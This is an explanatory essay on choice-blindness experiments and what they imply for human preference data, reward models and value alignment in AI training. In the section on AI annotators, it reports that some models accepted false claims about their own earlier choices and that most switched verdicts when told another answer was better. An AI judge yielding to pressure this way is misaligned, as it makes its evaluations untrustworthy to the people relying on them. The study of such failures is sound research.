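A person who has just explained why she likes a face she did not choose may come to like it more. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) describes 2014 research by Johansson and colleagues in which people chose again after the experimenter had falsely presented a face as their earlier choice. People became more likely to pick that face, and their ratings of the faces shifted the same way. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) also reports that people's preferences changed soon after a switch, but the effect was gone a week later.

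Changes in political attitudes lasted longer. Strandberg and colleagues gave 140 people a tablet survey of 12 political proposals, with a sliding scale for each answer. The experimenter then went over four of the answers with them. The tablet had moved two of these to the other side of the scale, but participants could click a button to change any answer. A randomly chosen half only had to read out each statement and say where their answer was on the scale. The others also had to explain why they held that view, and the experimenter didn't argue or comment. Everyone rated the proposals again a few minutes later and once more after about a week. The researchers didn't reveal the switches until then.

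Participants corrected about half of the switches. In both groups, attitudes moved towards the false answers and were still shifted a week later. The shift was considerably larger among people who had explained the answers. A second experiment with 232 people had the same result. In that experiment, people with better analytical skills corrected more switches, but people who were more involved in politics did not.

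The researchers chose at random who had to give reasons, so this is good evidence that giving reasons made the change bigger. That part of the effect may not require deception. In a 1954 experiment that Strandberg and colleagues cite, Janis and King had people role-play arguing for predictions, such as how many movie theaters would still be open in three years. People who argued for a prediction moved towards it more than people who only listened. Participants who explain an answer also spend longer thinking about it, and other research has found that extra thinking time alone can make attitudes more extreme.

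Whatever the mechanism, a reason made up after the fact can affect what a person says later. A participant who defends an answer she didn't give, such as that the state should take over the schools, is wrong about what she thought a few minutes earlier. But if she still favors the proposal a week later, her argument has probably become part of the reason. This leaves open whether the new attitude is as much her own as the old one was.

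Choice blindness can also shift religious attitudes. In *I once was blind*, McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025) reversed people's answers to questions such as whether there is life after death and whether religion is a force for good in the world. In all three studies, a substantial share of participants accepted and justified the reversed answers. Religious attitudes measured afterwards had shifted towards the false answers by more than one standard deviation, a large effect. Religious people noticed the switches no less often than atheists did, so the researchers found no sign that either group held its views less firmly.

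It is less clear why the false answers have these effects. *The right face at the wrong place*, which reports a related experiment, suggests that people might adjust their preferences to resolve a conflict with what they think they chose, or might want to be consistent. Memory could also explain part of it. *Self-delivered misinformation* (2017) describes an experiment in which people answered a questionnaire, failed to notice some of the switches made to their answers, and later took a memory test on the same statements. When they had missed a switch, they gave an answer closer to the false one 68% of the time, while they changed 19% of the answers that nobody had switched.

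The two figures are not perfectly comparable, because people probably miss switches most often on statements they were unsure about, and they would change more of those answers anyway. But uncertainty alone should have produced many changes in other directions, and only 2% of the changes were. So some people in the political experiments may have been repeating the answer they remembered giving. Arguing for an answer also makes it easier to remember, so the larger shift among people who gave reasons doesn't rule this out.

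Political attitudes are much steadier outside these experiments. Strandberg and colleagues mention a study that found party affiliation unchanged over almost four decades. People's opinions can stay stable for most of their lives because nobody gives them a false record of their views and asks them to defend it.

### Noticing a switch and saying so

All these detection rates come from what people told the experimenter, and someone can notice a switch without mentioning it. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest, a psychology news service, that interviews after the 2005 experiment confirmed that people weren't just afraid to speak up. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues tested this more directly in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025).

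The researchers had 41 people choose the more beautiful of two color photographs, 30 times. In eight cases, the computer then displayed the rejected photograph for five seconds, and participants had to explain why they had chosen it. An eye tracker measured their pupils, which widen when something surprises a person. At the end, the researchers revealed that they had switched some pictures, gave participants a sheet with all the pairs, and asked them to identify the switched ones.

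Participants mentioned 56% of the switches when they happened. They later identified 83% of the switches they hadn't mentioned, and wrongly picked out fewer than one pair each on average. Only 10 of the 41 participants mentioned the first switch when it happened, but 31 later identified it. Participants' pupils widened more after a switch, even one they hadn't mentioned, than after the correct picture.

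Ten people never mentioned a switch. Nine of them said they thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. One participant reacted to the first two with remarks like "Huh? I did not choose that" and then gave reasons for choosing them anyway. Eight of the ten confirmed that they had justified pictures they had not chosen. If these people knew at the time that the pictures were wrong, they were going along with what they took to be the task rather than confabulating, because confabulation is sincere.

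This is strong evidence that researchers can wrongly assume people didn't notice a switch because they didn't mention it. However, Grassi and colleagues got much weaker results in a second experiment, in which 23 people chose between black-and-white photographs of women's faces, as in the original research. These participants mentioned 60% of the switches, but later identified only 29% of the rest. They also wrongly identified about 9% of the unswitched pairs as switched, so some of their correct answers were probably guesses. Across both experiments, the researchers estimate that people had noticed about two-thirds of the switches they didn't mention, but 115 of these 135 cases come from the color photographs.

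The memory test has another weakness, which Grassi and colleagues acknowledge. Participants already knew about the switches when they took it. A participant could look at a pair, remember explaining the picture of the lake, and realize only then that she would never have preferred it to the mountain. She would correctly identify the switch even though she hadn't noticed it when it happened.

The pupil measurements don't have this problem, since the eye tracker recorded them before anyone knew about the switches. With the faces, people's pupils widened even after switches that they neither mentioned nor identified later. Grassi and colleagues take this as a sign that people had noticed. An earlier study by Pärnamets and colleagues found the same widening but attributed it to mental effort in people who were unaware of the switch. Grassi's interpretation is convincing for the color photographs,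 where people could also say which pictures were wrong. For faces, the brain may still register a mismatch that the person never becomes aware of.

### Politeness and trust

People who notice a switch may stay silent because it's awkward to accuse an experimenter of a mistake. Grassi and colleagues think this could matter even more in the original experiments, where the experimenter sat across the table. The evidence on politeness is mixed. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) write in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* that studies have consistently failed to find that people who are more compliant, or more anxious to make a good impression, miss more switches. Grassi and colleagues describe the same literature as inconclusive.

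Marchant and colleagues investigated trust in researchers instead, because people who assume that researchers don't make mistakes have good reason to doubt themselves when something looks wrong. In the first of three experiments, 77 students chose between faces on a computer and explained each choice by clicking a button, such as "Eyes" or "Nose". They could also click "I chose the other card". After the first of three switches, some of the students saw a fake Windows error message and went for help. An actor playing the researcher then fixed the problem, either confidently or while admitting that he didn't really know how.

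On the next switch, 44% of the students who had met the incompetent researcher clicked "I chose the other card", compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of a group who had seen no error message. By the last switch, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

In the second experiment, the actor pretended to be another participant and chatted with 41 students in the waiting room about how good or bad the laboratory was. Of those who heard that it was bad, 25% reported the first switch, and none of the others did. The third experiment, run online with 442 people, used a welcome message that suggested the researchers were inexperienced, and this had a smaller effect. In both experiments, the difference had faded by the second switch.

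A remark in a waiting room can't have changed how much anyone liked a face. Marchant and colleagues suggest that a switch gives people a faint sense that something is wrong, and that how strong this sense must be before they report it depends on how likely they think a mistake is. In the second and third experiments, people with a low opinion of the researchers also reported slightly more switches that hadn't happened, as one would expect if they had become more willing to report a switch rather than better at noticing one.

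The same explanation may apply to political surveys. In two experiments reported in *Depolarizing American voters* (2020), people corrected only 12% of the switches when the experimenter used a magic trick on a paper form, but 41% when they answered on a computer. The experiments differed in other ways too, but the researchers suggest that people know computers malfunction, whereas nobody expects a pen mark to move. Someone who sees her own mark on a paper form might reasonably, though wrongly, conclude that it shows what she thinks, since the alternative is that she made several large mistakes in a simple questionnaire.

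Trust and politeness can't be the full explanation, though. Marchant's participants only had to click a button to say that they had chosen the other card, without contradicting anybody, but in the first two experiments they did so for only 20% and 14% of the switches. Johansson and colleagues had expected most people to catch the switches immediately if their task was to look for them. Marchant and colleagues cite a 2023 preprint by Vogel and colleagues, *Choice blindness without deception*, which reports that people still miss some false feedback even when looking for it. Some people therefore do fail to notice, although researchers can't yet say how many.

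### Preferences behind a missed switch

If an experimenter switches Ana's answer about the flag, she will object only if she had a definite view when she marked the form, remembers it, and compares it with what the form now says. She also has to trust her memory more than the paper and think the matter worth raising. If she says nothing, any one of these conditions could have failed, and only the failure of the first would mean that she had no real opinion.

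Someone with a stable preference, who would choose the same face every time she saw a pair, might still forget within seconds which one she pointed to. Grassi and colleagues note that people are remarkably bad at recognizing and remembering unfamiliar faces, and this probably explains why their participants identified so many more of the switched color photographs. Detection can also depend on how the researcher asks. Marchant and colleagues describe an experiment by Petitmengin and colleagues in which an interview designed to help people recall how they had made their choice raised the detection rate from 33% to 80%. The interview would have helped little if people had never had any basis for their choices.

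Weak preferences seem to play a part. In both of Grassi's experiments, people mentioned more switches when they had been confident in their choice. Some said they had hardly cared. One participant said the pictures were very similar and added, "It was a 50:50 decision." People like this may change their minds when they see the other picture, since it suits them just as well. They could then truthfully say that they like it, even though they would be wrong to say they had chosen it all along.

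People notice switches more often when the options are familiar. Grassi and colleagues cite an experiment in which children choosing between well-known chocolate brands noticed about 85% of the switches. But people may still miss a switch when the choice matters to them. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (2014) found that making a choice personally relevant didn't help participants notice switches. Offering money didn't help in Grassi and colleagues' first experiment either, though nearly all the participants were already well motivated.

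Hall and colleagues consider two ways to explain away the reversals in moral opinions. The first is that an opinion isn't real if a person will defend its opposite a few minutes later. They are reluctant to accept this because it would mean that about half of the Swedish population had no articulated view on the most prominent moral issues of the day. The second is that the rating scale failed to capture what people really thought. But participants often defended the reversed answer convincingly, so it would be hard to persuade them that their original answer was their true view.

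A third possibility is that a person cares about both privacy and protection from terrorism, and leans towards privacy when she fills in the form. If the form is then altered to show that she favors surveillance, she can defend that answer by describing a concern about terrorism she already has, rather than inventing one. She is still wrong about which side she chose. But both of her arguments may express things she values, and her original answer was evidence of how she weighed them at the time. Hall interprets the experiment similarly. He told Scientific American that it reveals "how open and flexible people can actually be", and that standard surveys are bad at capturing how complex people's attitudes are.

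This explanation works less well for the people who chose the end of the scale and still missed the reversal. Someone who marks complete agreement that surveillance should be forbidden expresses no support for the opposite view. Perhaps some of these people misread the statement the first time or marked the extreme without much thought. Others may have had a strong opinion but trusted the form more than their memory. The experiment can't distinguish between these cases, because it records only that people accepted the reversed answer.

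To find out whether someone has a settled preference, a researcher has to ask the same question again without interfering in between. The voting experiment did this with the 47 people who kept their own answers, and their voting intentions hardly changed. Those who received false answers came from the same streets in the same weeks, so their preferences were presumably about as settled at the start. The false answers therefore changed many preferences that would otherwise have stayed the same.

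## Tests of whether feedback given to AI reflects settled preferences

The choice blindness experiments don't show how often people hold settled preferences when nobody interferes with their answers. This matters for preference training because it treats every recorded choice as evidence of which answer is better. Training can still work if some choices are wrong, but how much harm mistaken or arbitrary choices do depends on how the reward model turns choices into scores.

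Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

A reward model gives two answers to the same request, A and B, the scores r(A) and r(B). The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the gap between the scores, z = r(A) − r(B), into P(A over B), the probability that an annotator picks A. This probability is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A scores one point higher, and 95% if A scores three points higher. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability. Training adjusts the scores to make annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

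In *Lecture 8* of a course on preference training, Lambert argues that people's preferences meet almost none of the conditions that guarantee a single score can represent them. Preferences change over time, depend on how a question is framed, and are sometimes circular. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no three scores can fit all their choices.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose that 80% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B. If they all mark the answer they prefer, a reward model fitted to their choices will score A above B by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Now suppose that 20% of the labels flip at random. A keeps four-fifths of its 80% (64%) and gains a fifth of B's 20% (4%), so its recorded share is 68%. The gap falls to ln(0.68/0.32), or 0.75. The reward model now predicts a weaker preference, but it still ranks A above B, as it would at any flip rate below 50%. Collecting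 more labels would make that ranking more certain, but it wouldn't restore the original gap.

If more than half of the labels flip, the order reverses. At a flip rate of 60%, only 44% of the labels would favor A. So many flips are unlikely across a whole dataset, but they could happen with one kind of item. For example, annotators who can't check a medical answer might usually pick the more confident one, even where they would prefer the cautious one if they knew the facts. The reward model would then learn the wrong order for such answers, no matter how many labels it was trained on.

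Errors that all go the same way reverse the order sooner. If only people who prefer A make mistakes, the order reverses once just over 30% of all labels are wrong. An annotator with no preference therefore does little harm by guessing at random, since her guesses only shrink the gap. She does more harm if she chooses by something irrelevant, such as which answer is longer, because other annotators may do the same.

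The 80% could mean that four out of five annotators would always pick A, or that every annotator would pick A four times out of five. Under the formula, the reward model learns the same scores either way. Researchers would have to ask the same people again to find out which is true.

### Asking the same people again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test. Participants compared two AI answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one of which drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, rising to 74% when they had first called it "much better" and falling to 59% when they had called it "slightly better". In some of the remaining cases, they may only have changed their judgment to "about the same", which was also an option.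 The researchers then used only the stronger preferences to build their reward model.

If everyone had a settled preference and each answer missed it 20% of the time, as in the example above, two answers would match 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The result is close to that, but with only ten people, the true rate could be quite different.

People also change their answers when the format changes. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course judge answers to 720 requests from a public dataset by the AI company Anthropic. Each annotator rated answers one at a time from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose between the same answers in pairs. Their ratings agreed with their choices in only 60% of cases. In another 28%, they had no preference in at least one format, and in the remaining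 12% they contradicted themselves.

For comparison, two different annotators using the same format gave the same verdict 54% of the time with single ratings and 59% with pairs. When the format changed, people departed from their own earlier verdicts almost as often as they differed from each other, although they contradicted themselves outright a little less often than they contradicted someone else. The items that caused sharp disagreement overlapped by only about 25% between the formats. Nobody repeated the task in the same format, so some of these changes may be ordinary wavering unrelated to the format.

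In the largest of these experiments, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as their number of children, years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that came up twice in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order each time. They analyzed responses from 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

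On average, people departed from their own most common answer to a repeated comparison about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven features favored one patient and only one favored the other. Someone who tossed a coin every time would have departed from their most common answer only about 35% of the time, so 20% is a higher rate than it may seem. Still, even on the hardest comparisons, most people were far from guessing.

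Keswani and colleagues argue that these changes aren't just random noise, because people were less consistent when a comparison was hard for them, when they weighed more features, and when they took longer to answer. But random error could also explain the link with difficulty. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people will waver more when two options are close, since a gap near zero between the options' scores means a probability near 50% of choosing either. Better evidence of real change is that many people came to rely more on whichever feature they found most important. They may have been working out what they thought, or they may have been tired and wanted to finish.

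Inconsistent people's choices were also harder to learn. The researchers trained a separate model on each person's choices, and the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because no model can predict a choice that the person makes differently each time.

### A switch on the annotator's screen

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used the choice blindness method to test annotation directly. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from the same Anthropic dataset. After half of their choices, a new page showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked them to justify choosing it. Four times per person, the answer shown was the one they had rejected. The page didn't show the other answer, so people had to rely on memory to notice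 the switch.

The 50 participants objected to only 18 of the 200 switches, so 91% went unnoticed or at least unmentioned. Thirty-nine participants never objected. But 40% of the 50 showed some sign of awareness during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards, including nine who never objected but described the switching in the questionnaire.

Wu also sorted the justifications by which answer they described.

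| What the justification contained | Number of switches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the chosen answer | 18 | 9% |
| Details of the answer the person had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Details of the answer shown in its place | 42 | 21% |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

The third row contains the clearest confabulations. One participant had chosen an answer that mentioned the planet Venus to explain how Lucifer came to be called the morning star. The page then showed the answer the participant had rejected, which called Lucifer itself a planet. The participant praised this answer as "specific and accurate" for saying that the planet was the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon.

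More people, however, described the answer they had originally chosen. Of the 111 justifications in which people mentioned details of one answer without objecting, 69 (62%) fitted the original choice. These people may have started typing from memory without reading the page, or noticed the switch and carried on. Either way, they seem to have remembered something they liked about their choice. We can learn little from vague justifications, such as "Good response. I like it", because people also write such things about answers they did choose.

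The boundaries between these groups are somewhat uncertain. AI models sorted the justifications and Wu checked the sorting by hand, but a second round of AI raters reclassified 13 that the first round had classed as describing the switched answer.

### From missed switches to wrong labels

Wu argues that it makes no difference to training whether people missed a switch or noticed it and kept quiet, because both produce "the same corrupted training signal". But a missed switch doesn't corrupt a label by itself. In ordinary annotation, nobody switches the answers, and the platform records the choice before asking for any justification. If Ana picks answer A and later defends answer B, the reward model is still trained on her choice of A.

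Wu's experiment suggests that showing annotators their recorded choices and asking for explanations would be a poor way for developers to find recording errors. Wu mentions one such error, a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting it changed which answer counted as preferred in nearly half of the examples, and people discovered it only by inspecting the data months after the dataset's release.

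The experiment would also matter if people missed switches because they had no settled preference. They might instead have forgotten the answer or trusted the page, as with faces and political opinions. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher could have people judge the same pairs on two different days and switch their choices only after the second judgment, since false feedback can change what people prefer. If people mostly missed switches on pairs where they had changed their mind between the two days, that would link missed switches to unsettled preferences. Showing both answers on the justification page would also make the result depend less on memory. Wu leaves repeated judgments to future work.

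Wu reports that participants' choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, not much better than chance. However, people with firm but different tastes would also disagree with each other, so this doesn't show that anyone's preferences were unsettled.

### AI models as annotators

Since developers often replace human annotators with AI models, Wu also tested fifteen models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o-mini. Each model chose between two answers and explained its choice. Wu then calmly told the model that it had preferred the other answer and asked it to say more. Nine models almost always corrected the false claim, accepting it in at most 1.5% of cases. The other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases.

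The models could reread what they had written, so they didn't need to remember it to catch the mistake. When Wu had them initially state their choice without reasons, four of the fifteen accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly every mistake, so some apparently depended on their written reasons much more than others.

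In another condition, Wu correctly told the models which answer they had chosen, said the other one was much better, and asked them to reconsider. The median model switched in 91% of cases, excluding two models because of a coding error. This is a different failure from choice blindness, since the models had accurate information about their choice. It wouldn't affect a label that a developer had already recorded, but it is a problem for anyone who lets an AI judge discuss its verdict with an interested party.

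### Reward models trained on reversed labels

Wu's third experiment deals with labels that are actually wrong. Wu randomly reversed 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels in about 160,000 comparisons from Anthropic's dataset, then trained reward models of two sizes on them. The smaller had 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the larger had 2 billion.

Developers commonly check a reward model's accuracy, meaning how often it ranks a new pair of answers the way an annotator did. The small model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed, and by 4.5 points with 30% reversed. The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the gap in the small model, and reversing about 33% halved it in the larger one.

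We would expect this from the worked example, because random errors shrink the gap before they change the order, and accuracy depends only on the order. A developer who looked only at accuracy could therefore miss a lot of damage.

The damage also affected some rankings. With 10% of the labels reversed, the small model ranked 11% of test pairs differently from its uncorrupted version, and with 30% reversed, it ranked 20% differently. Wu then generated 64 answers to each of 200 requests and had the reward models pick the best. A reward model trained on the original labels scored these picks lower as the share of reversed labels rose, and at 50% they were no better than random picks. Yet the corrupted models' own scores kept rising as they chose from more answers, so a developer watching those scores would have thought the answers were improving.

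The reward models were bound to fail at 50%, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information. At the lower rates, which are more relevant to real annotation, the models were much less confident but still learned a good deal about what annotators preferred.

Wu also reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, which nearly destroyed what the models learned. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. Wu considers this especially worrying because people are most likely to be unsure about close pairs. But people who guess when unsure would still get about half of those pairs right, whereas Wu reversed every one. The experiment shows how harmful systematic errors on close pairs would be, but it doesn't show that annotators make them.

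Other research suggests that some errors are systematic. Wu cites a 2025 study by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues in which simple changes to the wording or display of the task shifted annotators' preferences. Such a shift won't average out across annotators if they all see the same version of the task.

### Preferences, guesses and confusion

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, that developers should check whether annotators' answers are preferences before deciding how to combine them. The paper distinguishes four types of answer.

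| Type | How the answer comes about | What it tells us about the person's values |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no opinion but answers anyway | Nothing |
| Constructed preference | The annotator puts a preference together on the spot, from whatever stands out | Something, but it may not hold in another context |
| Measurement artifact | The annotator misreads the task, uses the scale wrongly or isn't paying attention | Nothing |
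| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real attitude, though perhaps not a fully formed one | The most |

The idea of non-attitudes comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. Many of them apparently had no opinion, but answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Annotators comparing two AI answers can be required to favor one even if they have no preference. Lambert describes an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, which Anthropic used for early versions of its model Claude.

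The idea of constructed preferences comes from research on decisions. In experiments from 1971, people chose one option over another but assigned a higher numerical value to the one they had rejected. The political scientist John Zaller later proposed that people hold many relevant considerations and answer from those that come to mind, so the same person could sincerely give different answers on different days. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such answers can be worth learning from. If an annotator picks A in three contexts out of four, she has a weak preference for A.

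Researchers test whether feedback reflects settled preferences by checking whether a person gives similar answers when the same item comes up again, when the wording or order changes, and when different items concern the same value. A person can pass all of these checks and still mislead a developer. For example, if one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both may answer consistently while rating different things.

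### Repeated answers in PRISM

For the first check, Ghafouri and colleagues used PRISM, a 2024 dataset in which people rated AI answers in conversations on a 100-point scale. They looked for cases where the same person had rated nearly identical material at least 15 points apart, and found 136 among 683 candidate pairs (20%).

This figure overstates how often people contradicted themselves. Only 65 of the 136 cases had identical AI answers as well as identical user prompts. In the other 71, people had rated different answers differently, as annotators should. In 44 of the 65, the answers also came from the same AI model.

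The researchers classed 25 of these 44 (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps seeing it as balanced the first time and evasive the second.

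The 57% is a share of cases that the researchers selected because the ratings were inconsistent, so it doesn't mean that 57% of all annotations are non-attitudes. We can't work out the true share from these cases because they leave out everyone who gave similar ratings twice.

The classification also depends on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They decided that nobody could have one about a greeting, so they classed all 18 inconsistencies on greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. Seven of the other non-attitudes concerned factual questions. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, and the researchers classed none of those as a non-attitude. Their clearest examples of people having no preference are therefore about small talk, although they are most concerned about questions of value. Random ratings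 of "Hi there!" may make an AI slightly worse at greetings, but we can infer little from this about whether it has learned people's values.

### Reworded requests and harm ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of wording using *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. Among the prompts, the researchers found three pairs that they considered equivalent. In 71% of cases, people rated the two versions within 15 points of each other, but in 17% the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

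The three pairs produced quite different results:

- For two harmless questions about the education of executives at the bank Goldman Sachs, only 5% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points.
- For two questions about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% did, but the average ratings were almost the same (48 and 49).
- For two requests for ways to raise a nuclear reactor's power while overriding its safety systems, 24% did, and the average fell from 80 to 65. One person rated the first version 100 and the second 0.

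The differences largely cancelled out for the questions about apps, as random errors do, but not for the reactor, so averaging over more people wouldn't remove the effect there. But one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and people could reasonably disagree. The first reactor prompt mentions ignoring alarms and rapidly increasing reactivity, while the second mentions maximizing power output, which may sound more like an engineering goal. A reader who doesn't know how reactors work might see a real difference. In the researchers' own survey on wording, about 13% of participants rated equivalent prompts at least 15 points apart, but the survey had only 15 participants.

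The paper reports that leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The appendix gives smaller numbers: the verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when the researchers used only the more consistent half of the annotators, and on 11 (7%) when they used only the less consistent half. Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the 18.6% figure may combine the two comparisons.

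"Inconsistent" also has an unusual meaning here. Annotators rated each prompt only once, so the researchers grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or harm to children. They then compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied in randomly chosen groups of prompts. People whose ratings varied a lot within a theme counted as inconsistent.

But Li and colleagues wrote their prompts to range from completely benign to clearly harmful, so two prompts about children may deserve very different ratings. Someone who rates everything about children as dangerous could then look more consistent than someone who separates a parent's question from a predator's. The more consistent annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as a sign that unstable judgments lean towards permissiveness. It might instead mean that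 people who react to the topic are stricter than people who react to the details.

Li and colleagues also included many borderline cases to study disagreement, and a verdict near the midpoint of the scale flips easily. They simulated panels of only five annotators, as small panels are common in practice. To show that inconsistency caused the reversals, one would need to compare their number with the number that occur when half of the annotators are removed at random.

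### Rival explanations

Inattention is the simplest rival explanation for the inconsistent ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that people who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear items still gave inconsistent ratings elsewhere, and that inconsistency depended on the wording and type of content. So a few careless people can't have caused all the inconsistency, but usually careful people could still have had lapses, and they might well pay least attention to greetings. The researchers themselves blame inattention or confusion for some ratings, such as a 91 for an answer that merely repeated the user's words.

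Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a more elaborate statistical model, such as one that estimates how reliable each annotator is, could fit the data, but they argue that it would still treat different problems as different amounts of the same noise. An answer from someone with no opinion should have no influence, while an answer that depends on wording may still be informative about that wording. This is a good reason to separate the types in theory, but a single recorded choice doesn't reveal its type, and the researchers acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look identical.

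Developers could also argue that since preference training already works, the errors must average out. The researchers correctly reply that systematic errors don't, and the reactor prompts may be an example. They answer the objection that checking is expensive by saying that repeating a small share of the items would be enough to detect the worst problems. They also expect human judgments to remain important for safety, personalization and evaluation, even if developers come to rely more on tasks with answers that a computer can check.

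Other evidence suggests that much of the disagreement between annotators is more than noise. Li and colleagues found that AI models predicted harm ratings better when adapted to the individual annotator. This would be impossible if each person's ratings were random, although the models may have improved partly by learning that some people give higher ratings than others.

Ghafouri and colleagues concede that nobody knows how common non-attitudes and constructed preferences are in the data developers use, or whether removing them would produce better reward models. Developers could estimate how common they are by having annotators judge a random sample of ordinary items twice. To test whether removing them helps, developers could train one reward model on all the labels and another on the filtered ones, then see which better predicts what people choose after they have had time to think.

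## The argument that AI would be aligned to rationalizations

Suppose developers removed every careless or arbitrary label from their data. Annotators always chose the answer they preferred, and everyone who wrote a principle meant it. An AI that learned perfectly from this material could still learn the wrong thing if people's reasons and principles are mostly stories they tell afterwards. Laid out in steps, Hargadon's argument goes like this:

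1. The reasons and principles that people state often did not produce their judgments.
2. A person's values are whatever does produce their judgments.
3. AI training takes in stated reasons and principles.
4. The AI generalizes from them to new cases.
5. So the AI acquires people's rationalizations instead of their values.

The first step is true if "often" means "in many of the situations psychologists have studied". But they mostly picked situations where they expected mistakes, and nobody has measured how often people's everyday moral explanations are wrong.

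This step also needs a further premise, that people's principles and verdicts differ in cases that matter. An AI would use a principle to reach verdicts on new cases, so a developer needs the principle to give the same verdicts as the person would. The principle can do this without having caused the person's verdicts, just as a barometer can predict a storm without causing it. On McHugh and colleagues' theory, stated values predict most verdicts but fail in unusual cases. The match may improve with time, since Jefferson argues that confabulated reasons can constrain what people do later.

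### Two learners

Suppose Ana says it was wrong for a man to steal his neighbor's heart medicine, for Julie and Mark to have sex, and for the woman to use her flag as a rag. She also says that acts are wrong only when they harm someone. Unlike the students Royzman interviewed, she believes that Julie and Mark came to no harm, and she believes that using the flag as a rag harmed no one. A developer trains one AI on her three verdicts and another on her principle, then tests both on two new acts.

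| Act | Ana | AI trained on her verdicts | AI trained on her principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing the medicine | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Julie and Mark | Wrong | Wrong | Not wrong |
| Using the flag as a rag | Wrong | Wrong | Not wrong |
| New: two men kiss in a park | Not wrong | Depends on the rule it inferred | Not wrong |
| New: a factory secretly leaks an odorless poison into a river | Wrong | Depends on the rule it inferred | Wrong |

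The AI trained on verdicts may misjudge the new acts because many rules fit the three verdicts. It might have inferred that acts are wrong if they are harmful or break a taboo, or if they would shock Ana's neighbors. If her neighbors disapprove of men kissing, the couple's kiss is wrong under the second rule, although Ana has no objection to it. The factory's leak might be acceptable under the same rule, since her neighbors can't be shocked by a leak they don't know about. More verdicts would rule out some of these rules, but the AI would always have to generalize beyond the cases it had seen.

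Which AI has learned Ana's values depends on what "values" means. If her values are the dispositions that produce her verdicts, the AI trained on her principle is wrong about the siblings and the flag. The argument assumes this meaning, and on that assumption it succeeds in this example, because that AI has learned a principle that Ana professes but doesn't judge by. The other AI matches her on all three original acts, but it has learned her dispositions only if it inferred the right rule.

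If Ana's values are the principles she endorses, the AI trained on her principle does better, and Ana has failed to apply what she believes. But she may hold other principles she hasn't mentioned. If someone asked her about the flag, she might say that people should honor their country, which conflicts with her claim that only harm matters. An AI that learned only that claim could get one of her principles right and miss the rest.

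Both AIs could be wrong about what she would endorse after reflection. She might conclude that what a woman does with her own flag is nobody else's business, but that siblings shouldn't risk damaging their relationship, even if no damage results. Then the AI trained on her verdicts would be right only about the siblings, and the AI trained on her principle would be right only about the flag. Training an AI on both her verdicts and her principle would at least give it evidence that they conflict, and it could ask her about the conflict.

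The example assumes that Ana believes nobody was harmed. If she privately doubted this, as Royzman's students did, her principle would fit her verdict on the siblings. An AI trained on the principle would still disagree with her, but only because it took the story literally. It would be wrong about her factual beliefs, which is easier to fix than being wrong about her values.

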